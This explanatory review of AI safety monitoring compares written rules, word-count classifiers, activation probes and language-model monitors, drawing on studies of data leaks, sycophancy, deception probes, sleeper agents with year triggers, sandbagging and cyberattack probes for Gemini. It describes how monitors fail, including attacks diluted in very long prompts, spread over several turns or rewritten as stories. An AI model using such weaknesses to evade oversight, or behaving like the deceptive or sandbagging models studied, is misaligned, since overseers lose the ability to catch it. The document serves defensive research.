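*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) describes a task on which a very short written rule did far better than language models. In an AI service with many customers, a software fault can put one customer's data into another's reply. In the task, a customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. The monitor reads only this exchange and must approve or block it.

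Xu created 40 fields of this kind, each with four equally plausible values. A clean reply contains the customer's own value, and a leak contains someone else's. When Xu drew both values at random from the same four, a leaked value looked exactly like a genuine one. In other versions, some or all of the leaked values came from a different field, producing replies such as "your delivery address is O+".

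Xu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks that the monitor blocks and the share of clean replies that it approves. Guessing scores 50%, and so does always giving the same verdict. No monitor that reads a single exchange can score above a certain limit, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let *A* be the set of exchanges that a monitor approves. Write P₀(*A*) for the probability that a clean exchange falls in *A*, and P₁(*A*) for the probability that a leak does. Then

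balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(*A*) + 1 − P₁(*A*)] = ½ + ½[P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*)]

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that P₀(*A*) − P₁(*A*) can take for any set *A*. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV

A monitor reaches this limit if it approves exactly the exchanges that are more probable without a leak than with one. TV is 0 when clean exchanges and leaks are statistically identical, and 1 when they never look the same.

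Suppose that 20% of leaks show a value from the wrong field and the rest look like clean replies. TV is then 0.2, so no monitor can exceed 60%. A monitor that blocks only replies showing a value from the wrong field reaches this limit, because it approves 100% of clean replies and catches 20% of leaks.

Xu's 20-line membership check follows this policy by blocking any reply whose value is not on the requested field's list. It reached the limit at every level Xu tested. When every leak showed a value from the wrong field, the check scored 100%, while nine language models averaged 60.9% and the best of them scored 70%.

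Unlike the models, the check had the lists of allowed values. Xu argues that the models didn't need them, since general knowledge is enough to tell that O+ is not an address. As a control, Xu ran a version in which one particular value from the field's own list marked each leak. Only someone who knew how Xu had built the test could use that clue, and the check and the models both scored about 50% on this version.

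The models' instructions made a large difference. Xu first told them only that they were a privacy monitor and should decide whether the exchange was safe to release. When Xu added a rule to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. For leaks that looked exactly like clean replies, it stayed near 50%, as the proof requires.

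Much of the check's advantage therefore came from Xu's knowledge of what form the leaks would take. Dawes likewise credited experts with knowing what to look for. The test also suited a membership check unusually well because every genuine value was on a list of four. No one could list every valid delivery address, so a real service would need a looser check that made some mistakes. Even with the rule, though, the models scored 16 points below perfect, and Xu could not explain the remaining gap.

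The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, were old by late 2026. They had at most 40 tokens for a verdict, which left almost no room for reasoning. Newer models that reason before they answer might well recognise a blood type in place of an address. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, but with only nine models, the study could have detected only a strong relationship between capability and performance.

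### Cases that no single record can settle

The limit applies however capable the monitor is. If a customer lives at 12 Mill Lane and the reply gives 9 Station Road, nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake, so even a better model would need information from outside the exchange to find it.

Xu tried two sources of it. One was the customer's true value from the company's records. The other was a second run of the same request after changing the other customer's data, since a reply that changes as a result must depend on that data. Xu tested both with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. The average balanced accuracies were:

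| Information available | Without a comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% (models had to imagine a second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

Imagining a second run didn't help because the imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. When Xu let the models answer that they could not verify the exchange, they did so in only 12.6% of the undecidable cases. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies.

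Someone has to decide which differences count when comparing two runs. Xu tested this with replies that could also leak data in a passing remark. When the rule covered only the requested value, the models caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere, and they flagged 0.9% of clean replies. When any difference counted, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean replies, because a language model words its answers differently each time.

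The same limit applies to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a user states a true belief and the model agrees, nobody can tell from that exchange alone whether it would also have agreed with the opposite. In Xu's test, monitors scored 49.6% on single exchanges. They averaged 83.9% when given a second run, in which the user took the other side, and a rule for comparing the two. But individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and some that did well at spotting leaked data did badly here. A company would have to test this method separately for each model and each kind of misbehaviour.

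### Word counts and probes against GPT-5.2

Single records often contain some evidence, even if people find it hard to see. Ivanova and colleagues looked for such evidence in chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They compared word-frequency classifiers and several kinds of probe with monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. These monitors received a description of the task and, in some versions, a few labelled examples.

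Most of the nine tasks concern Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers obtained the right answers by running the model many times. For instance, they labeled a point in its reasoning as close to the end only if at least 45 of 50 continuations from that point stopped soon.

Their main score is the catch rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor gets right. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1. On data unlike the training data, the results were:

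| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within 100 tokens? | All probes had AUROCs above 0.90; GPT-5.2 did worse than chance |
| Will Google's Gemma use a command to delete itself after users keep calling its answers wrong? | Linear probes were among the best; word counts and GPT-5.2 were moderately above chance |
| Did the model agree only because the user had stated a preference? | Word counts lost the least accuracy; GPT-5.2 and the probes fell to chance |
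| Did the model defer to a hint from a "Stanford professor"? | 0.67 for the best probe, 0.46 for GPT-5.2 without examples, 0.40 for word counts |
| Will this reasoning raise or lower the model's stated confidence? | All were near chance or below; word counts and probes fell furthest |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Most were near chance; word counts scored 0.24 |
| Is this reasoning unusually long for the question? | GPT-5.2 did better than word counts and most probes |
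| How undecided is the model partway through? | All did worse than always predicting the average |
| Which earlier sentences does the answer depend on? | No method did well; word counts did not apply |

On six of the nine tasks, the best method that was not a language model outperformed the best GPT-5.2 monitor. The gap was largest in predicting when the model would stop reasoning. GPT-5.2 predicted that it would stop soon in at least 93% of the unfamiliar cases, but it did so in only half. That test used only 58 texts. In the self-deletion task, the probes and the GPT-5.2 monitors that gave numerical scores had similar AUROCs, so most of the gap between them came from poorly chosen thresholds.

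Word counts scored only 0.246 at spotting unusual answers, about what guessing would achieve. That score therefore had little room to fall on unfamiliar data, where word counts kept 98% of it and were the most stable method.

The comparison favours the simple methods in two ways. First, they learned from many labelled examples, more than 46,000 in the task about when reasoning stops, while GPT-5.2 had a handful at most. For this reason, Ivanova and colleagues do not conclude that probes or word counts are better monitors. Second, the researchers looked for tasks on which reading the reasoning falls short, because they wanted a test for new methods. They explain that most of their tasks are unrealistic largely because language-model monitors already do well on realistic ones. We therefore can't use the six wins out of nine to estimate how often a simple monitor would win in practice.

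*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks of the same kind and reports that no method did best on all of them. Human reviewers and language-model monitors with optimised prompts often did no better than chance. These results support a narrow use of simple classifiers. If a developer can collect thousands of labelled examples of one behaviour, a classifier may find a pattern in them that neither people nor language models notice by reading.

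### Winning for the wrong reason

A classifier may also learn a pattern unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to detect. Long chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so a classifier could predict the end from length alone. Ivanova and colleagues prevented this by including, within each 500-token band of length, equal numbers of chains that were and were not near their end. They had a similar problem with the professor's hints. When a hint could be wrong, monitors reached AUROCs above 0.96, often just by checking whether the model's answer was right. They then made every hint correct, which removed the shortcut and made the task much harder.

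Monitor benchmarks can have the same fault. In one standard sabotage-detection dataset, the labels leak through the style of the code. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) found that a word-frequency classifier outranked 20 of 24 prompted language models on this dataset.

In tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, surface features of the answers have also predicted the labels. HaluBench took 10,000 of its examples from an older benchmark in which true and false answers differ in length. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six surface features of the answer, such as its word count, separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.971. The classifier did not receive the question or the source text, so it could not check any facts. On a medical benchmark, the six features reached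 0.821 and word count alone reached 0.710.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) recommends a similar check for tests in which the safety of a request depends on the scene in a picture. The check measures how well a logistic regression can predict the label from properties of the image file other than the scene it shows, and how well models can predict it from the request alone.

Xu found a flaw in the first version of the customer-data test. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two language models had judged that none of the 40 fields could be decided from one exchange. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ranked, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher one. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 30,000 tries. Repairing the test overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, models with access to the customer's true value had scored 90%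 on the first version, partly by relying on the size of the leaked value. Their score fell to 68.2% after the repair.

A word-count classifier can score highly even on a sound dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports scores between 0.70 and 1.00 for word counts on 14 public safety datasets. In some of them, the words may be evidence of harm, since an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic. A difference in length between true and false answers would be a flaw, because length does not make an answer false. Researchers can check for such flaws by reading the classifier's largest weights, or by removing the suspicious difference and testing again.

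Researchers can also collect data in matched pairs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless response to the same request, so a monitor cannot succeed by recognising the topic, though the two responses may still differ in style. Large classifiers can learn narrow patterns too. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter language model on 153,581 examples, it improved mainly at detecting misbehaviour similar to those examples.

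A simple baseline is therefore worth running even for a developer who would never use it as a monitor, because it helps check whether a dataset is a good test of monitors. If a language-model monitor has an AUROC of 0.96 on a dataset where a word-count classifier reaches 0.95, the result provides little evidence that the monitor can detect harm that word counts would miss. A low baseline score is less informative, because each baseline can reveal only certain leaks. For example, a word-frequency classifier that adjusts for the length of the text could miss a leak through length, so researchers need to test length separately.

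## Linear probes compared with language-model monitors

Unlike a word-count classifier, a linear probe can pick up meaning that depends on word order, because the monitored model has already processed the text.

### Training a probe

A probe's developer has to fit weights to labelled texts and choose a layer, a method for pooling the token scores into one score for the whole text, and a threshold.

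Researchers usually choose which layer to probe by trying several. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared layers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and chose layer 31 of 80. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) got the best results about three-quarters of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4o.

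Pooling matters because a long text may contain one alarming word among many harmless ones. Suppose a probe gives the four tokens of a short text the scores −1, −1, 4 and −1:

| Pooling method | Score of the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the token scores | 0.25 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 4 |
| Last token | Score of the final token | −1 |
| Softmax | Average in which a token with score *s* counts in proportion to e^(*s*/5) | 1.4 |
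| Attention | Average in which a second list of weights sets how much each token counts | Depends on the second list |

McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them. They think this is because judging the stakes usually requires the whole conversation.

Logistic regression assigns a penalty to each training text. If the probe's estimated probability of harm is *p*, the penalty is −ln(*p*) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − *p*) for a harmless one. A *p* of 0.62 gives a penalty of 0.48 if the text is harmful and 0.97 if it is harmless. The training program changes the weights step by step to lower the average penalty. A developer who accepts a false alarm rate of 1% can then score 1,000 new harmless texts and set the alarm threshold between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores.

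A linear probe has far more weights than Goldberg's rule, which uses five scales. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights, or 16,384 with attention pooling. A probe on all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer would have 188,416. By Dawes's rule of thumb, the 46-layer probe would need about three million labelled texts.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe on about 8,000 texts, less than one per weight, and it still worked on new data. Probes therefore can't owe their success to having few weights to estimate, which is the old explanation for why simple rules succeed. A probe may also be simpler than its number of weights suggests. A project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rewrote probes as weighted sums of as few as ten of the model's activation lists and kept their performance on the task. Such a probe has only ten numbers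 to fit once the lists are chosen, though choosing them is also a way of fitting the data.

Harmful examples for training probes are often scarce. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* reports tests on spam and dishonesty with one to ten positive examples. Adding many negative examples worked better on average than using equal numbers of positive and negative ones. Having a language model generate extra positive examples helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but too many generated ones made the probe worse.

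### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. To create the training texts, GPT-4o first generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages that people in those situations might send, in four languages and several tones. Particular words made the early examples too easy to tell apart, so the researchers trained a classifier on word counts and removed the examples it classified most easily.

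They tested the probes on six other collections, including medical records, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five of the six contained text from real people. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, and the researchers left out the ambiguous ones. In a check, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6% of the time. The average AUROCs were:

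| Monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 |
| Probe on Gemma 3 27B | 0.913 |
| Probe on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a prompt | 0.929 or 0.970 (the paper gives both) |
| DeepSeek V3, reasoning before it answers | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning before it answers | 0.960 |

The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion. This comparison leaves out the computation that produces the activations, which is fair only if the monitored model is running anyway and the developer has access to its internals.

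At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the prompted 70-billion-parameter model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a false alarm rate of 20% to 40%. In one of their tests, a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model checked only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain. Together, the two did as well as the fine-tuned model did when it checked every case alone.

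McKenzie and colleagues report that the probes' average AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 with 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, and above 0.97 with 256, which was better than any of the language-model monitors. But they did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so while the result is strong evidence that such labels are valuable, it is only weak evidence that probes make better use of them than language models do.

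The labels also favoured the probes. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so a probe could learn how GPT-4o applied the term "high-stakes", while a prompted model was not trained on those labels. A stronger model would lose points wherever its answers differed from GPT-4o's labels, even if its answers were right. The probes also did much better than a word-count classifier, but the researchers had removed the training examples from which such a classifier could have learned most easily.

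The probe made some odd mistakes on hand-written examples. It gave a high score to an example about a person who had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit, and a low score after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could miss requests about "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people in the street scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why.

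### Stronger language models

That comparison used older language models, Llama 3.3 from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and much stronger monitors are now available. The probes may have improved too, since a more capable monitored model can supply better activations. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the one on the eight-billion-parameter model, and *Training Reliable Activation Probes* reports that probes on larger models needed fewer positive examples.

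Tillman and Mossing compared probes on GPT-4o with asking GPT-4o directly. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, negative film reviews and the model's own wrong answers to obscure factual questions. Asking the model worked well when labels were scarce, but the probes did better with enough labels, especially at detecting wrong answers. A model may state a false answer as confidently as a true one and fail to recognize the error when asked, even though its activations differ between true and false answers.

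Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question about the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and training a probe on the activations that followed the question. This needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe but takes more compute, because the model has to process the passage again. A model acting to protect itself or a copy could also recognise the question as a check, whereas an ordinary probe adds no text that could reveal the check.

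They think they understated what prompting can do, because they put little work into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. For common kinds of harm with plenty of labelled text, a small classifier may therefore be a stronger alternative to the probe than a large language model.

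Ivanova and colleagues made a more recent comparison, with GPT-5.2, but concentrated on tasks where reading the text is not enough. None of these studies compares a probe with the strongest monitors of late 2026 on ordinary misuse, so the exact gaps they report, whichever method did better, are a poor guide to today's gaps.

### Deception probes

For deception, the labels are harder to get. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential attempt by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) to train a probe for it. The two texts in each training pair contained the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", but one began with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and the other with an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model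 had received. Natarajan and colleagues used a version that ignores the last five tokens, so it relies only on activations from before the statement turns out true or false.

Despite this simple training, the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on an evaluation). But it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. Parrack and colleagues later found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play, which suggests that the probes partly detect whether a model is stating facts or making things up.

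Natarajan and colleagues tried the same type of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They also trained probes with other pairs of instructions, many of them aimed at a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Some of the AUROCs were:

| Test | Original instructions | Best instructions for that test |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
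| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

A value of 0.374 means that the honest answers usually got higher scores. The right-hand column overstates the probes' performance because the researchers picked the best probe for each test after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance, using separate examples, it averaged 0.721. The choice of model may also explain part of the gap from the earlier results.

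The wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation between 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer for 3%. Natarajan and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Probes trained on part of a test set scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it for nine of the ten sets. So something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within each set, but it differs from set to set, and some of it may have nothing to do with lying.

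A probe with a perfect score may have learned to detect something other than falsehood. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on true and false answers about geography and then separated true from false answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. There were only 12 facts in each subject. All the lies also followed the same template, and *Rift* cautions that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

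### Sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built probes for sleeper agents, models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One such model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. The researchers tested whether a probe could predict misbehavior before the model wrote anything.

The first probe used just two training texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One continued with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one list from the other:

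*w* = *x*("no") − *x*("yes")

The probe then scored each new prompt by the weighted sum *w*·*x*. The AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned code, years or security flaws. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different triggers and bad behaviour, and it correctly found nothing in a Claude model without the special training.

Other tests made the success less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to misbehaviour reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 probes with random weights did badly, but the best reached 0.953. The difference between the two states was so prominent in the model's activations that many different weighted sums could detect it.

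The researchers suspected that their own training had made it so prominent. They wrote that their work provides little information about deception that arises naturally, and left open whether such probes would work on it at all. Later tests often have the same limitation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage and catch deception that a model never puts into words, but some of its data come from models fine-tuned to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt began with a trigger, such as a man's first name or a formal greeting.

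### What a probe reads

Researchers often make a model sandbag for a test by telling it to. The instruction is then part of the text, and a probe may respond to the instruction without detecting any intention to do badly. Such a probe would be little use against a model that sandbagged without being told to.

In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo and colleagues tested whether probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy depend on text that gives the behaviour away. When they filtered out such text, such as the instructions or the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROCs fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 before filtering. For sandbagging, they did hardly better than guessing, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.89 before filtering.

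These drops in performance weaken one argument for probes, that activations reveal what a model keeps out of its text. They don't show that language-model monitors would do better, because those monitors would lose the same clues. They also matter less for detecting misuse, where the monitor should judge the text of the request.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured how much activations tell a monitor beyond what is in the text. Four open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families read stories from people who asked whether they had been in the wrong. Each prompt included a hint about the answer the user wanted. The monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

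Some monitors received the activations from the original run. Others received activations from the same model as it read an altered copy, such as a paraphrase or the same words in a different format. If the monitor needs only the text, the copy should serve as well as the original. The results for the four models were:

| What the monitor used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's reply when asked directly | 0.64–0.80 |
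| How strongly the model preferred its answer to the alternative | 0.92–0.96 |
| Activations from a paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Activations from the same words in a different format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from the same words after an extra instruction | 0.95–0.97 |
| Activations from the original run | 0.96–0.98 |

The original activations consistently outperformed the best copy, but by at most 0.014. Their advantage was larger on stories where a paraphrase would have changed whether the hint swayed the model. On those stories, the model's preference between the two answers, which had worked well overall, was much less reliable.

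Activations can carry information that the text lacks. Oldfield and colleagues added a random list of numbers to a model's activations in some runs and subtracted it in others, and their monitors learned to tell which had happened. In the test with hints, though, any monitor that could read the transcript as well as the watched model could would have had access to most of the useful information. Their monitors, which were small sets of extra weights throughout the model, were also more powerful than linear probes, so a linear probe might extract less information from the same activations.

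Asking the models directly worked poorly here, but this was a weak form of language-model monitor. The models were medium-sized, had no training for the task and could not reason before answering.

### The cost of validation

Probes appeal to developers partly because training one on a few examples seems to let them detect deception without working out how the model represents it. In the essay *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo argues that this only postpones the work, because developers need to understand the model later to check whether the probe works.

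To measure a deception probe's error rates, researchers need correctly labeled examples of real deception. A false statement does not by itself show deception, because the model may be mistaken or playing a role. If researchers instruct the model to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction. If they train a model to deceive, they must show that it does so for the reasons they intended. They also need honest models for comparison, but these may write in a different style or at a different length, which can change the probe's scores for reasons unrelated to honesty.

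Boxo's argument applies only to behaviour that nobody can judge from the text alone. Boxo considers probes highly reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, where a person can read the prompt and decide whether it is an attack. The argument does not apply to the results from McKenzie and colleagues, which also concern behaviour that a person can judge from the text.

The best reply is that labels can come from experiments on behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a hint had changed a model's answer by running each case with and without the hint and comparing the answers, which did not require understanding the model. Ivanova and colleagues similarly determined what a model would do by running it many times. Boxo accepts that extensive tests of behaviour may be good enough.

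This reply covers misbehaviour that researchers can define by such a comparison and repeat at will, but not a model that would deceive only once, in a situation that nobody can stage convincingly. That difficulty affects every monitor of hidden deception. Researchers need the same correct labels to measure the error rate of a language model that reads transcripts, so Boxo's argument is no reason to prefer such a monitor to a probe.

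### Numerical noise and model updates

Unlike a checklist, a probe may score the same text slightly differently from one run to the next, because the model's activations vary. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the two 0.4s are added first, the sum is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. The order can change with the number of requests that a server processes together.

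Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how often this changes a probe's verdict. The test used 768 probes on three open models, with different number formats and different numbers of simultaneous requests. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed between two runs on the same input:

| Where the probe read the activations | All cases | Model wrote the same tokens | Model wrote different tokens |
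|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Probes that read the prompt were almost perfectly consistent. When probes read later text, most changes in their verdicts happened because rounding had led the model to write something else, so the probe was judging different text. With more precise 32-bit numbers, changing only the number of simultaneous requests altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

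In a common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests altered 2.1% of the model's first tokens but only 0.14% of the probes' verdicts on the prompt. A language-model monitor that writes out its reasoning may well be less repeatable than a probe, since every token is another chance for two runs to diverge.

Most of the changed verdicts did not show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because verdicts that became wrong roughly balanced those that became right. The changed verdicts still matter to a company that must explain why it blocked one user and not another. Khatri used film reviews and spam as tasks, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they work at low false alarm rates on harder cases.

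Fine-tuning the monitored model is more likely to degrade a probe than quantization is. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, changed the models and retested the same probes. After quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, only 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more in AUROC. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% lost that much, depending on the method, and about 14% fell below 0.70.

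Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes related to refusals degraded least. The signal was usually still present but had moved. In a separate set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels. A monitor that reads only text needs no such repair, although it may also do worse if the updated model writes differently.

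### Adding interaction terms

A linear probe gives each activation a fixed weight, whatever the values of the others. *Beyond Linear Probes* tests what happens when a probe can also use products of activations:

score = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + …

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The third multiplies pairs of activations, so the effect of one can depend on the value of another, and later terms multiply up to five activations together. A layer with 5,376 activations has more than 14 million pairs, too many to fit a separate weight for each. The method therefore computes 64 weighted sums of the activations for each level of interaction and raises them to the matching power, from the second to the fifth. Squaring a sum includes the products of pairs, since (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*².

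*Beyond Linear Probes* compares the two kinds of probe on harmful prompts, many of which their writers had designed to get past safeguards. It reports F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct and reaches 100 for a perfect monitor:

| Watched model | Linear probe | With interactions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
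| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The gains are small considering that the larger probe on Gemma has about 1.4 million weights and the linear probe has 5,377. The most likely reason is that the monitored model has already combined the words in most of the ways that matter, leaving little for the probe to add. The gain was larger for certain categories of harm, up to 10% on some models. A developer can save computation by adding the extra terms only when the linear part gives an uncertain result.

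The extra terms allow an exact calculation of how much each pair of activations contributed to a score. For a request to build a nuclear bomb, the total was 18.11, and two of the most influential pairs added 0.005 each. However, the researchers acknowledge that people can't easily make sense of the combinations.

The linear probe on Gemma had an F1 of 97.83 on texts held back from its training collection, but only 88.03 on the benchmark's separate test set. This drop is about 12 times as large as the gain from adding interactions.

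## Tests on data unlike the training data

A monitor can do well on new examples from its training collections and badly on text from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between a monitor's training data and the data it processes in use. The sepsis model that did much worse in Michigan than in its maker's tests had this problem, and so do many probes.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from 2025. They took their prompts from separate sources:

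- **Training:** about 3,200 texts, nearly all short. They included attack requests labelled by security experts and ordinary prompts from one Google product. Only 41 were conversations of several turns.
- **Validation:** short attack requests, and ordinary prompts from a different Google product that had nothing to do with coding. The researchers used these to choose among trained probes and to set thresholds.
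- **Test:** five collections of attacks and four of harmless prompts. The ordinary prompts were all about coding, which made them unlike those used for validation.

Some of the test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by padding short requests with code from public repositories. They put each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

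The weighted error that they minimised to set each probe's threshold was:

weighted error = (sum of weight × error rate) / (sum of weights)

The weighted error gives false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. With only two validation collections, ordinary prompts and attacks, the error is (50*F* + 5*M*) / 55, where *F* is the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts and *M* is the miss rate. A threshold with *F* at 0.1% and *M* at 15% has an error of 1.45%. Lowering the threshold until *F* is 1% and *M* is 8% raises the error to 1.64%, so the higher threshold is better by this measure. These weights suit a service where nearly all users send harmless prompts.

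The plain linear probe, which averages its token scores, missed 14% of the short attacks, 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts, 63% of those spread over several turns and 70% of known jailbreaks.

Poor training may explain part of this. On a set of unrelated tasks, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.94. They think their training settings suited larger probes better. But better weights would not have solved the problem with long prompts.

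### Pooling and long prompts

Suppose that a harmful request contains ten suspicious tokens, each with a probe score of 5, and that every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the average is

(10 × 5 − 10 × 1) / 20 = 2

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is

(10 × 5 − 899,990 × 1) / 900,000 = −0.99993

A harmless prompt of the same length has an average score of −1, so the attack raises the average by only 0.00007. Each of the ten tokens would need a score of about 90,000 to bring the average up to zero.

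Attention pooling has the same problem, but at longer prompt lengths. If each suspicious token counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the ten suspicious tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 1.1% in the long one. An attention probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones.

A monitor can avoid this dilution by using the highest token score, which is 5 at either length. But a longer harmless prompt then has more chances to set off a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has one chance in 100,000 of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would set off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would almost always set one off.

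Kramár and colleagues tried a milder version of this on their linear probe. They kept a running average that moves halfway towards each new token's score, and used the highest value it reached. They also designed a probe that averages over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, with attention weights, and uses the highest of those averages. This ten-token probe is one of their non-linear designs. The error rates, in per cent, were:

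| | Linear, plain average | Linear, highest running average | Ten-token probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Spread over several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten as stories by a language model | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
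| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
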